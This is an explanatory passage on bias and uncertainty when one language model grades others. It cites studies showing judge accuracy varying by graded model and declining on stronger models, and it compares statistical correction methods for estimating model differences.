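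*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which an automated judge was less reliable for one model than for another. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was little better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but clearly better with Qwen's.

| Method (Fiedler, biology questions) | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
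|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 points | |
| Judge's scores alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One Rogan–Gladen correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate PPI++ correction for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Applying the shared correction was worse than applying none. Separate corrections got the direction of the difference right but overstated the lead, and their interval narrowly excluded the true value. An unlucky set of labeled items could explain that error, but it is also a reason to be cautious with a judge this weak.

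Correcting several models' scores with one average difference has a similar weakness. Mozer points out that this moves every group's score by the same amount, so the differences between groups stay as biased as before, however many expert ratings are collected. The invented team should therefore correct each of its four models' scores using that model's own sampled items, even though this leaves only about 48 items per model.

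A judge may also become less accurate as the models it grades improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on older, weaker models' answers to math problems, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger models. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of judge and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. A team that adds a model to its study should have the experts score a fresh random sample of that model's responses before it applies any correction.
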